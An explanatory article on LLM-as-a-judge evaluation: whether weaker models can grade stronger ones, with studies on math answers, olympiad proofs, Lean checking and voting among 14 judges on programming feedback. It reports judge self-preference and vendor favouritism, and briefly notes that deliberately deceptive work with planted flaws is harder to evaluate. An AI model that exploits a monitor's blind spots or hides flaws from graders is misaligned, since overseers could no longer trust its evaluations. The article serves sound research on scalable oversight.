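# Whether a weaker AI model can reliably grade a stronger one, and how expert panels check the answer

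## What it takes to grade a more capable model

A language model acts as a judge when it grades text that another model, the candidate, has written. The judge receives the task, one output or two to compare, and instructions on what counts as good. It returns a score, a preference between the two outputs, or a pass/fail verdict, often with a written explanation. Developers use these grades to compare models and to monitor products in service. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of the practice, also describes the use of judges to label data and to provide scores that steer the training of new models.

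The judge is often less capable than the candidate. It may be cheaper to run, or the candidate may be its developer's newest model and no stronger one exists to grade it. Grading a stronger model is a different problem from training one on a weaker model's labels, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). In that training, the strong model could become more accurate than its labels because it already had relevant knowledge, whereas a judge's mistake stays in the grade.

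The difficulty of the judge's job depends partly on its instructions. The judge may have to give only an overall impression, or it may have a rubric, a list of specific conditions the output must meet, and check each one separately. A developer can also give the judge a reference answer, which is known to be correct, to compare with the output.

### Why developers use judges

*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends grading with ordinary code wherever a program can check the answer, for example by running a test suite. But code can reject a correct output that takes an unexpected form. The guide treats human graders as the gold standard, but they are slow, expensive and often have to be experts. Model judges are a middle option that can handle free-form text. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with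 Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), their low cost makes large benchmarks, continuous monitoring and quick iteration possible.

As of early 2025, Anthropic's documentation advised developers to prefer many automatically graded questions with a slightly weaker signal over a few carefully graded by hand. This is good advice if the judge's errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out over many questions. But if the judge consistently errs in one direction, grading more questions won't reduce the bias.

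Chehbouni and colleagues accept that AI judges usually cost less than human ones, but judging can still cost more than the work being judged. In one file-conversion test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as converting the files.

### The capability gap and the information gap

An invented case shows the two ways a judge can miss an error. A candidate summarises an unpublished novel about two sisters who farm below a reservoir. One night someone opens the sluice and floods the neighbour's land. The village blames the elder sister, Ruth, and she lets them. A careful reader can work out that her younger sister, Agnes, did it, but only from a conversation about a pair of wet boots late in the book. The candidate's summary is fluent, well proportioned and right about nearly everything, but it wrongly identifies Ruth as the person who opened the sluice.

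Suppose a weak judge has the summary and the whole book. The book contains all the evidence it needs, but the judge has to find one scene among several hundred pages and connect the boots with the sluice, while a dozen other passages repeat the village's accusation. It may well match the summary to those passages and pass it. This is a capability gap, because the judge could not have worked out the right answer itself.

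A strong judge without the book would have no trouble with the boots if it could read about them, but it has only a coherent paragraph in which a woman floods a field. It might remark that Ruth's motive seems thin, but that would be a hunch, and plenty of accurate summaries would prompt the same one. This is an information gap, meaning that the judge lacks facts it needs to grade the summary.

The novelist would notice the wrong name at once and see that the summary has lost the point of the story, which is about a woman who accepts the blame for something she did not do. A strong judge with the full text would probably catch the name too, but it might underrate how serious the mistake is, because an author's intention is not always stated in the text. Some researchers therefore ask writers to grade summaries of their own work.

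The example of Ruth and the sluice shows a failure of faithfulness. A summary is faithful if the text it summarises supports every claim in it. Faithfulness is narrower than quality, which also includes how well the summary's content is chosen and how enjoyable it is to read.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured the information gap by giving the same judges the same outputs with and without the source. In one case, a user wanted to know what it typically costs to build an upper storey onto a home, and the candidate replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply, which reads like proper caution, found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When given the passages, the same judge pointed to one that put the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot.

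Kumar and colleagues then ran three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most capable judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did worse without the document than the cheapest did with it. Most of the quantitative predictions the researchers had derived from their theory failed, but this effect appeared in all eleven datasets behind the claims. Three judges are too few to show that no model could do better without the document, since a model that has memorised a famous novel, for example, doesn't need a copy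 to check claims about it.

Giving the judge the source does not always help much. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Apparently the judge still faced a capability gap, like the weak judge with the novel, because it could not make use of so much text.

A reference answer avoids both problems when a question has a single right answer. In the same experiments, a judge with the reference answer scored 0.919 on such questions, against 0.852 with the background material. On news summaries, however, a reference made the judge less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues placed a correct, human-written summary beside the article, balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618, and the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged as errors rose from 31% to 70%. In their view, two good summaries of one article select different facts, and the judge treated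 whatever the reference left out as unsupported.

A judge's relation to the candidate can also distort its grades. Self-preference, which Chehbouni and colleagues call self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to favour its own output, or that of related models, beyond its merit. A judge can also overrate a related model without favouritism, because both lack the same capability. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes how a GPT model grading clinical text by another GPT model may give high marks to errors that neither can recognise, since the two learned from similar data and have the same gaps in their knowledge. For comparisons between vendors, *Beyond Leaderboards* advises using a judge from a different model family, although its own chatbot test did not do so.

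### What an agreement rate can hide

The usual way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with people's verdicts or with known answers. The agreement rate, which is how often two graders give the same verdict on the same output, is easy to understand but can be badly misleading because it combines two separate skills. The true positive rate (the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts) and the true negative rate (the share of faulty outputs that it rejects) measure these skills separately.

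If 75 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, a judge that accepts 96% of the correct outputs but rejects only 20% of the faulty ones will grade 888 of the correct outputs and 15 of the faulty ones correctly. Its agreement rate is 90.3%, lower than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything. These proportions are realistic. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), about 7.5% of the outputs were faulty, and most of the judges caught fewer than a quarter of the faults.

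Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, work out what such a judge does to a comparison between candidates. If x is the true share of correct outputs, then

measured pass rate = TPR × x + (1 − TNR) × (1 − x)

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. It follows that the judge multiplies any real difference between two candidates by TPR + TNR − 1. For the imagined judge this factor is 0.16. A candidate that is right 92.5% of the time gets a measured pass rate of 94.8%, and one that is right only 70% of the time gets 91.2%, so a gulf of 22.5 points shrinks to 3.6.

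Choosing the judge with the higher overall accuracy can therefore mean choosing the worse judge. Collot and colleagues give an example from their work at Meta, in which 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Acceptable responses passed, of 917 | 784 | 848 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

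Judge B has the higher accuracy only because acceptable responses are so common. The recommended metric is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to a judge's accuracy on acceptable responses and its accuracy on unacceptable ones, so it does not change when the mix of the two changes.

All this assumes that somebody knows which outputs are faulty. When the standard is a matter of opinion, the human ratings used to measure a judge's agreement may conflict with each other. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ratings that six volunteers had given to 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes. All six gave the same score for how well the message captured the change on only 8.5% of the messages. On nearly half, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. Studies of judges commonly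 replace such ratings with their median and treat it as the truth. He, Shan and colleagues used a fairer test, which compares each rater with the median of the others to set a human standard for the judges. The best judges from three earlier studies all fell short of a human rater overall, and three models from 2026 brought no consistent improvement.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

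The case for weaker judges rests on the observation that judging work is often easier than producing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that a sudoku that takes a long time to solve can be checked in moments, and that any layperson can see whether a website like Instagram works, although it takes engineers years to build. Psychologists have long known that recognising a name in a list is easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to the way language models tend to be better at verifying outputs than at producing them.

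Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, extended the principle to research in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and its reviewers spend perhaps 12 hours in total reading it, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Chance would produce much of this agreement. If a conference rejects three papers in four, two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree on about 62% of decisions.

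*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some direct evidence from language models. Three models wrote solutions to hard mathematical problems and then checked their own steps. The share of steps they checked correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. This is a low bar, because a checker that approved every step would score exactly the share that was right. The result therefore shows that the models could detect some of their own errors, but not how many.

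Theory gives only limited support to the idea that grading an answer is easier than producing one. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems are hard to solve even though anyone can check a solution quickly. But that belief concerns problems that already have a quick check, so it doesn't establish whether a given piece of writing has one. Checking is sometimes harder, and Wei concedes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a reason to expect this when many answers are acceptable. The writer needs only one of them and can pick a safe one, while the checker has to rule on any answer submitted, including borderline cases. A judge can guard against accepting wrong answers by rejecting everything it cannot confirm, but its true positive rate then falls, and a candidate loses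 marks for doing things the judge cannot follow.

In the easy cases, an error leaves a visible sign, such as a repeated digit in a sudoku row. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) lists other signs of a false claim, including broken syntax, bad arithmetic, and conflict with cited evidence or well-indexed facts. The summary with the wrong sister shows none of these unless the judge has the book and can use it.

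More capable models seem to leave fewer signs of their mistakes for a judge to find. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems with known solutions. In mathematics, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers by the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it to a wrong answer. The paper supports this explanation with a language model's count of surface errors, which became rarer as the models being judged improved. The count may have missed subtler errors, but the fall in the rejection rate was measured against known answers and held for nearly all the judges.

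This also undermines the previous section's simple arithmetic, which used the same true negative rate for every candidate. If the rate drops as candidates improve, the judge marks a larger share of a strong candidate's errors as correct than of a weak one's, and no single correction will fit both.

Leike acknowledged that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, and that if the reviewer is afraid to run the code, rewriting a program from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw planted in it.

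However, developers can do some of the checking in advance. Wei's examples are test cases for a program and an answer key for a mathematics competition. A judge with the key only has to compare two final answers, instead of solving the problem itself or following the candidate's argument line by line.

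## Mathematics: judging answers whose correctness is known

Many mathematical problems have one known answer, so researchers can compare a judge's verdicts with the truth instead of with other people's opinions. The information gap also largely disappears, because the problem contains everything the judge needs. A judge that grades badly here probably has a capability gap. These experiments depend on the answer key being correct, and even problems written by experts sometimes contain errors.

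### Judging without an answer key

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families as both candidates and judges. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice questions) and MATH (competition problems). A judge read two worked solutions and decided whether both were right, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the judges, first on all pairs and then on pairs with exactly one right answer.

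| Judge | GSM8K: all / one right | AQUA-RAT: all / one right | MATH: all / one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90 / 78 | 74 / 66 | 61 / 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89 / 77 | 72 / 69 | 62 / 80 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82 / 52 | 68 / 44 | 55 / 42 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64 / 28 | 61 / 24 | 50 / 23 |

The smallest judge did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. But larger models were not always better judges, as Qwen 2.5 14B outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model from its family on all three collections.

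The four best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both answers were correct, and did worst when both were wrong. This explains why, on MATH, the two strongest judges did better on pairs with one correct answer than they did overall.

All these models date from 2024, but later judges were lenient too. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 judges on single answers, and every one accepted more answers than were correct, by an average of between 11 and 22 percentage points. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a similar problem when 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 general prompts on a scale, without a reference answer. Their ratings changed between runs and clustered near the top, apparently because most responses look strong when there is nothing to compare them with.

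### Wrong answers from better models

Stephan and colleagues found that when one answer was right and the other wrong, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which candidate had written the right one. Judges did well if it came from the candidate with the better overall record, and in some cases Llama 3.1 70B judged correctly almost every time. When the weaker candidate was right, the judges' accuracy often fell below 20%. The difference between the two candidates' records accounted for more than 78% of the variation in accuracy.

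Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges favour better models even when those models are wrong, perhaps because better models write more convincingly. Another possible explanation is that a strong judge makes the same mistakes as a strong model. A question that a weak model gets right and a strong one gets wrong is unusual, and may mislead strong models in particular. A strong judge could then choose the wrong answer for its content, regardless of which model wrote it.

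To test whether style influenced the verdicts, the researchers trained simple statistical programs to predict them from surface features of the two answers. One set of features recorded which words appeared, and another recorded short sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. The programs predicted 70 to 75% of verdicts correctly without analysing the mathematics. This suggests that style influenced the judges, but it doesn't show that they ignored the reasoning. "Both correct" is a common verdict on easy problems, so a program that always guessed it would often be right. Good reasoning may also tend to be written in a recognisable style.

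Favouring the better model does little harm if the aim is to rank models. The large judges consistently preferred the more accurate candidate, and the small ones did so for over 90% of pairs. The judges were much less useful for choosing individual answers. On average, their choices were less than one percentage point more accurate than the better candidate's answers. Having the judge also solve the problem and taking the majority of the three answers worked at least as well.

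Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) designed *JudgeBench* so that the judge cannot rely on the candidate's identity. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each of the 350 pairs contains a right answer and a wrong one from the same model, so the two are similar in style. The questions cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The judge sees each pair twice, in opposite orders, and gets no credit if it contradicts itself.

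| Judge | All 350 pairs | 56 mathematics pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| o1-preview | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 80.9% | 87.5% |

Tan and colleagues compare these scores with 50% for random guessing. This comparison makes the weaker judges look worse than they are, because a judge that tossed a coin at each viewing would agree with itself only half the time and score 25%. The last three models in the table reason at length before they answer, and this clearly helped. o3-mini scored 70.6% with low effort, about ten points less than with high effort. It was the best judge in the paper in early 2025, but developers have released much stronger models since.

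### Whether the judge can solve the problem itself

Tan and colleagues also gave the JudgeBench questions to four of the judges to solve. Overall, a model's accuracy as a solver was close to its accuracy as a judge. GPT-4o scored 54.6% as a solver and 56.6% as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. Judging was easier than solving in mathematics, where Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 37.5% of the problems but judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Judging was harder in coding, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because a judge choosing between two answers has a fair chance of guessing right.

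These averages don't show whether a judge grades better on the questions it can answer. Lin and colleagues examined this question by question on MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level exam questions. They scored judges with F1, which combines the share of right answers that a judge accepts with the share of its accepted answers that are right. The judges scored between 86 and 91 out of 100 on questions they had answered correctly themselves, and between 33 and 55 on the rest.

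Most of that gap has little to do with the judge's knowledge. Questions the judge can answer are probably easy, so the candidate's answer is probably right too, and a lenient judge will be right to accept it. Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between answering a question correctly and grading it correctly, controlling for whether the candidate was right. It was positive for all 33 combinations of judge and dataset they reported, but below 0.3 for 25 of them and never above 0.5. A judge grades somewhat better on questions it can answer, but its ability to answer a question is weak evidence that its verdict is correct. The judges were mostly stronger than the candidates, and the correlation could be stronger when the judge is the weaker model.

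Lin and colleagues also had each judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. This raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average, which is unsurprising, since a judge with a wrong reference tends to give wrong verdicts. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved grading only for judges that could answer more than half the questions correctly. A weak judge grading a strong candidate is likely to fall below such a threshold, and would mark right answers wrong because they differ from its own.

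### Judges and newer candidates

A judge that works well now may do worse on a better candidate released later. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was better at these questions than GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 52.3% on the original pairs to 45.2% on the new ones. GPT-4o fell from 56.6% to 53.9%, although it no longer had to judge its own answers. But the questions also changed. The new set contained only questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes got wrong, and these may have been harder.

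Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, studied models trained specifically to judge answers. They trained three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, each in three ways, on pairs of right and wrong answers to olympiad-style problems. Some judges learned from the answers of older or smaller models, which solved about 25% of the problems, and others learned from the answers of stronger models, which solved about 45%.

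All nine judges trained on the weaker candidates' answers were less accurate on the stronger candidates' answers. Training on the stronger answers instead raised accuracy on those answers in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. With one exception, the judges trained on the stronger answers were also more accurate on them than on the weaker ones, so the stronger answers do not seem to have been inherently harder to judge. The judges trained on weaker answers did worse at least partly because the stronger answers were unlike those they had learned from.

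Updated judges graded the weaker candidates' answers almost as well as the old judges did. But almost all the judges did worse on problems they had not seen in training. Updating a judge also requires new answers marked as right or wrong. The researchers had an answer key for this, but in many other fields experts would have to mark the answers.

Training can help a small model judge a stronger one. Tan and colleagues tested a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B, which scores each answer separately. It chose the right GPT-4o answer in 62.3% of pairs, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary version of the same model and 56.6% for GPT-4o. Some of this advantage comes from the rules of the test, because a reward model's choice can't change with the order of the answers.

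### Giving the judge the solution

In *Graders should cheat*, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) ask how anyone can trust a grader that is weaker than the candidate. They propose giving the grader "privileged information" that the candidate doesn't have, such as a worked solution or guidelines for that particular question, so that the grader doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

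The researchers tested this on olympiad-level problems, of which GPT-4 Turbo could solve only about 10%. Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions, and several AI judges compared the same pairs. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a correlation with the experts of 0.34 on its own and 0.71 when given a reference solution. Two lighter models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemma 2 27B, did better with the reference solution than any judge did without it. On RewardBench, a broader test of judges, guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 82.1% to 88.0%, almost exactly the score of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro without guidelines.

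Much of the benefit of a reference answer in mathematics may come from the final answer alone. A simple program that compared only final answers reached a correlation of 0.60 with the experts. Kumar and colleagues report that their judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with a reference answer and 0.645 with neither the reference nor the background material. They note that part of this gain is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference. For grade-school problems, the most precise check in their experiments was a program that compared the output with the answer key.

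Giving a grader the solution does not stop it from favoring its own answers. In a separate test with questions about images, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues found that this preference could explain 43.3% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors without privileged information and 45.5% with it.

### Grading olympiad proofs

A proof is a harder test of the remedy because a valid proof may not resemble the reference solution, and an invalid one may resemble it closely but skip an essential step. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 11 models to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release, and later added answers from a few newer models. The four expert panelists had each been on their country's olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for it. Two of them independently graded the answers to each problem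 against a marking scheme.

Three models then graded the same proofs. They had the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer, so they had all the help that *Graders should cheat* recommends. The table shows the average total, out of 42, for six of the candidates.

| Candidate | Expert panel | o3-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
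| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

Two of the judges, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, often awarded points for unjustified or incorrect reasoning. The inflation was worst when o3-mini graded its own proofs, giving them about 22 times as many points as the experts did. It also ranked the experts' top candidate ninth of eleven and put QwQ first, though the experts had given QwQ almost no points. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ's simpler solutions were easier for the judge to interpret.

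The third judge, o4-mini, gave grades much closer to the experts' and was better at penalising errors that invalidate a proof. But the researchers estimated that it favoured answers from models by OpenAI, its developer, by 41.3%. They considered it unsuitable as the only grader.

Later graders are better at judging whether a proof is complete than how much credit an incomplete one deserves. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade proofs without a reference. On a seven-point scale, its grades for one set of olympiad proofs were wrong by an average of 2.32 points. Giving every proof the average grade would have reduced the error to 1.87. Gemini separated correct proofs from incorrect ones well, but it gave failed and partial proofs too much credit.

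Mahdavi and colleagues then collected several correct solutions to each problem from an online forum. The judge grouped them by approach, found the group most similar to the candidate's proof, divided a solution from that group into steps and split the seven points among the steps. This brought its grades closer to those of the human graders. The method suits proofs because the judge doesn't have to compare a proof with a solution that takes a different approach.

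An automatic grader's average over many proofs is more reliable than its grade for a single proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced ProofAutoGrader, whose grades correlated at 0.87 with human experts' grades in a comparison across 170 models. The paper still recommends using the grader to supplement human checking when the grade of an individual proof has to be right.

A cheap model may be good enough for pass/fail grading. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap open models agreed with the reference verdicts as well as the leading models did, at 1 to 10% of the cost. No cheap model was consistently best, so a developer would have to test several on its own material.

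Partial credit was still difficult in late 2026. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took reference solutions to the problems of the 2025 USA olympiad and planted errors in them that should cost a certain number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement of two points four times as heavily as a disagreement of one and corrects for chance:

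kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement) / (squared disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement is scored on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two experts' agreement with each other scored 0.76. Under ordinary grading methods, all models given the reference solution and marking scheme scored below 0.70, and the highest score without those materials was 0.53.

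The reference solution helped on average, but it made some smaller models worse, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often could not follow the reference and invented content instead. This seriously limits the remedy, because the weak judges that most need a reference may be the least able to use it. The test should also have made the reference especially useful, since each faulty proof was an altered version of it. The exact scores are uncertain because the test had only six problems.

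Better grading procedures can recover some of the loss. In the same study, a model wrote a justification for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rated how fair those grades were, rating the promising ones more often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from about 0.46 to 0.63. The procedure needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which do not exist for a new theorem.

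### Proof checkers

Proof checkers are the clearest case of a weak grader that can be trusted to grade a far more capable candidate. Lean, which many mathematicians use, is a programming language for writing proofs and a program that checks them. The checker's small core applies a fixed set of logical rules, but it cannot evaluate why a theorem matters or explain how anyone thought of the proof.

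Lean can check proofs reliably because the candidate has to do all the difficult work. In an ordinary-language proof, the author may call a step obvious and leave the reader to fill it in. Lean requires the author to supply every step in a form it can check, using only definitions, axioms and theorems already in the system. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive the rest may be. A more capable candidate can write a longer and stranger proof, but that doesn't make any single step harder to check.

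Lean's true negative rate is close to perfect, apart from possible bugs in the checker. Its true positive rate is weaker, because it rejects a sound idea if the formal version has a small mistake. Petrov and colleagues considered this too harsh for grading proofs that are mostly correct. Mahdavi and colleagues add that formal proofs are harder for people to read and that few areas of mathematics had good formal collections.

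Translating a proof into Lean used to take people a lot of time, but models can now do much of the work. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The Lean version was ready the next day, and the company published both versions with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Earlier that month, it had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems for which even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. That proof also came with a Lean version, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Lean checks these proofs the same way it checks proofs written by people, so nobody has to decide whether the models are trustworthy.

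Formal checking also works on human proofs too long for any one person to check. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, has a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, that experts had missed for years.

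People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not whether that statement is the famous conjecture or something easier with the same name. The difference can be small. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for the counting numbers, because subtraction must have some value and none of them are negative. A theorem that uses subtraction carelessly may therefore mean something its author never intended. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is true but worthless, since anything follows from a contradiction.

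The reviewer must also check the definitions the statement depends on. For the classification, these include the definition of a simple group and the descriptions of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, some of which are intricate. Other checks are easy to automate. For example, Lean allows an author to leave a gap in a proof or add a new axiom, but a single command lists every axiom a theorem relies on and reveals any gap. Someone who knows the subject must still compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, but they only have to read the statement and its definitions, not the proof.

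## Fourteen models judging feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues measured how well models judge one another's written feedback on student programs. They chose this task because a test suite, which can show that a program fails, can't check an explanation of what the student did wrong. Many different explanations may be correct, so there is no single reference answer. Each of 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, then judged the feedback of all 14, including its own.

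The programs were high-school students' answers to 69 assignments. A candidate model received the assignment, the student's code and the test cases, and returned a corrected program with comments on particular lines. The judge saw the assignment, both versions of the program, the comments and the test results, so it had all or nearly all the information the candidate had. It had to work out the student's mistakes, compare the two versions and mark each comment as valid or invalid. The judge's instructions attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, which may have made it more deferential, but the researchers did not test this.

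### Who supplied the true labels

People labelled about 6,000 comments, from only six candidates. The programs and the labels for GPT-4 came from *Improving the Coverage of GPT for Automated Feedback* (2023). Sahai, Ahmed and Leong, who wrote that paper, graded the comments themselves and later worked on the 14-model study. For the later study, human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the comments of five more candidates. They marked a comment as invalid if its suggestion was incorrect or it referred to something that was not in the code. In an example from the earlier paper, GPT-3.5 told a student that a function definition lacked a colon, although the colon was there.

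The labels depend on what counts as a fault. Sahai and colleagues counted unnecessary suggestions, such as a neater way to write a line that already worked, as false. By that standard, 72.0% of GPT-4's comments were correct. The later study accepted such suggestions, which raised GPT-4's figure to 86.5%. The 14.5-point increase is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six candidates under the later definition. Claude 3 Opus was best, with 95.4% of its comments correct, GPT-4 was worst, and the other four were between 92.8% and 93.5%.

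### How lenient the judges were

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the correct comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the faulty ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most faulty comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest correct ones (83.8%).

Gemini's balanced accuracy was still higher than a typical judge's, at 0.69 against about 0.6. But a developer who chose judges by agreement rate would probably reject it, because its verdicts would match the human labels only about 82% of the time, less often than those of a judge that accepted everything. A model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, also did not predict how many faults the model caught.

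For a judge that accepts 96% of correct outputs and rejects 25% of faulty ones, Collot and colleagues' pass-rate formula becomes, with p as the true share of correct outputs,

observed pass rate = 0.96p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 + 0.21p

| True share correct | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 87.6% |
| 86.5% (GPT-4) | 93.2% |
| 90% | 93.9% |
| 95.4% (Claude 3 Opus) | 95.0% |
| 100% | 96.0% |

A 30-point difference between candidates at 60% and 90% shrinks to about 6 points. The real difference of 8.9 points between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 would shrink to 1.9. With about 900 comments from each model, a difference that small could arise by chance.

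The judge does not flatter every candidate. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out, an imperfect judge overstates weak candidates and understates very strong ones. For this judge the change comes at 94.9%, above which the correct outputs it rejects outnumber the faulty ones it accepts. Lee and colleagues recommend running the formula backwards to recover the true share, a method that statisticians developed for medical screening tests:

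p = (observed pass rate − 0.75) / 0.21

Dividing by 0.21 also magnifies mistakes. If the observed pass rate is off by one point, the corrected figure is off by almost five.

### Letting a minority reject

Jain and colleagues compared several ways of combining the 14 judges. They scored each method by its largest error across the six labelled candidates, where the error is the gap between the estimated and true share of correct comments. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 points, passing only 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments when 92.8% were correct. Assuming that every comment was correct would have given a largest error of 13.5 points.

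At first, a majority vote did little better than the worst judge, and its largest error was 14.8 points. A comment needed eight "valid" verdicts to pass, so missing verdicts counted against it, and 9.7% of verdicts were missing because judges had not followed the required format. After the researchers repaired most of the missing verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

The minority veto rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges object, even if the rest approve it. Because lenient judges seldom object, a few objections are good evidence of a fault. A single objection would be too weak a reason to reject a comment, since all 14 judges agreed in approving only about 58% of the correct comments. Missing verdicts do not count as objections, so they do little harm. After the repairs, the veto's largest error was 2.8 points. The researchers needed human labels to find that four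 was the best threshold.

The veto was much better at estimating a candidate's overall quality than at sorting individual comments. It rejected only 30.9% of the faulty comments, though the majority vote rejected even fewer, 19.2%. The veto's estimate was close because it also rejected 4.5% of the correct comments. When about 7.5% of comments are faulty, these wrong rejections nearly offset the faulty comments it accepts. At the same error rates, a candidate that was right only 60% of the time would appear to be right 85% of the time. No voting rule can catch the 26% of faulty comments that all 14 judges missed.

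### Correcting the judges with human labels

The second remedy is to estimate each judge's error rates and adjust for them. Fourteen judges grading 14 candidates produce 196 observed pass rates. The pass-rate formula links these to 42 unknowns, which are each candidate's true quality and each judge's true positive and true negative rates. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the observed pass rates.

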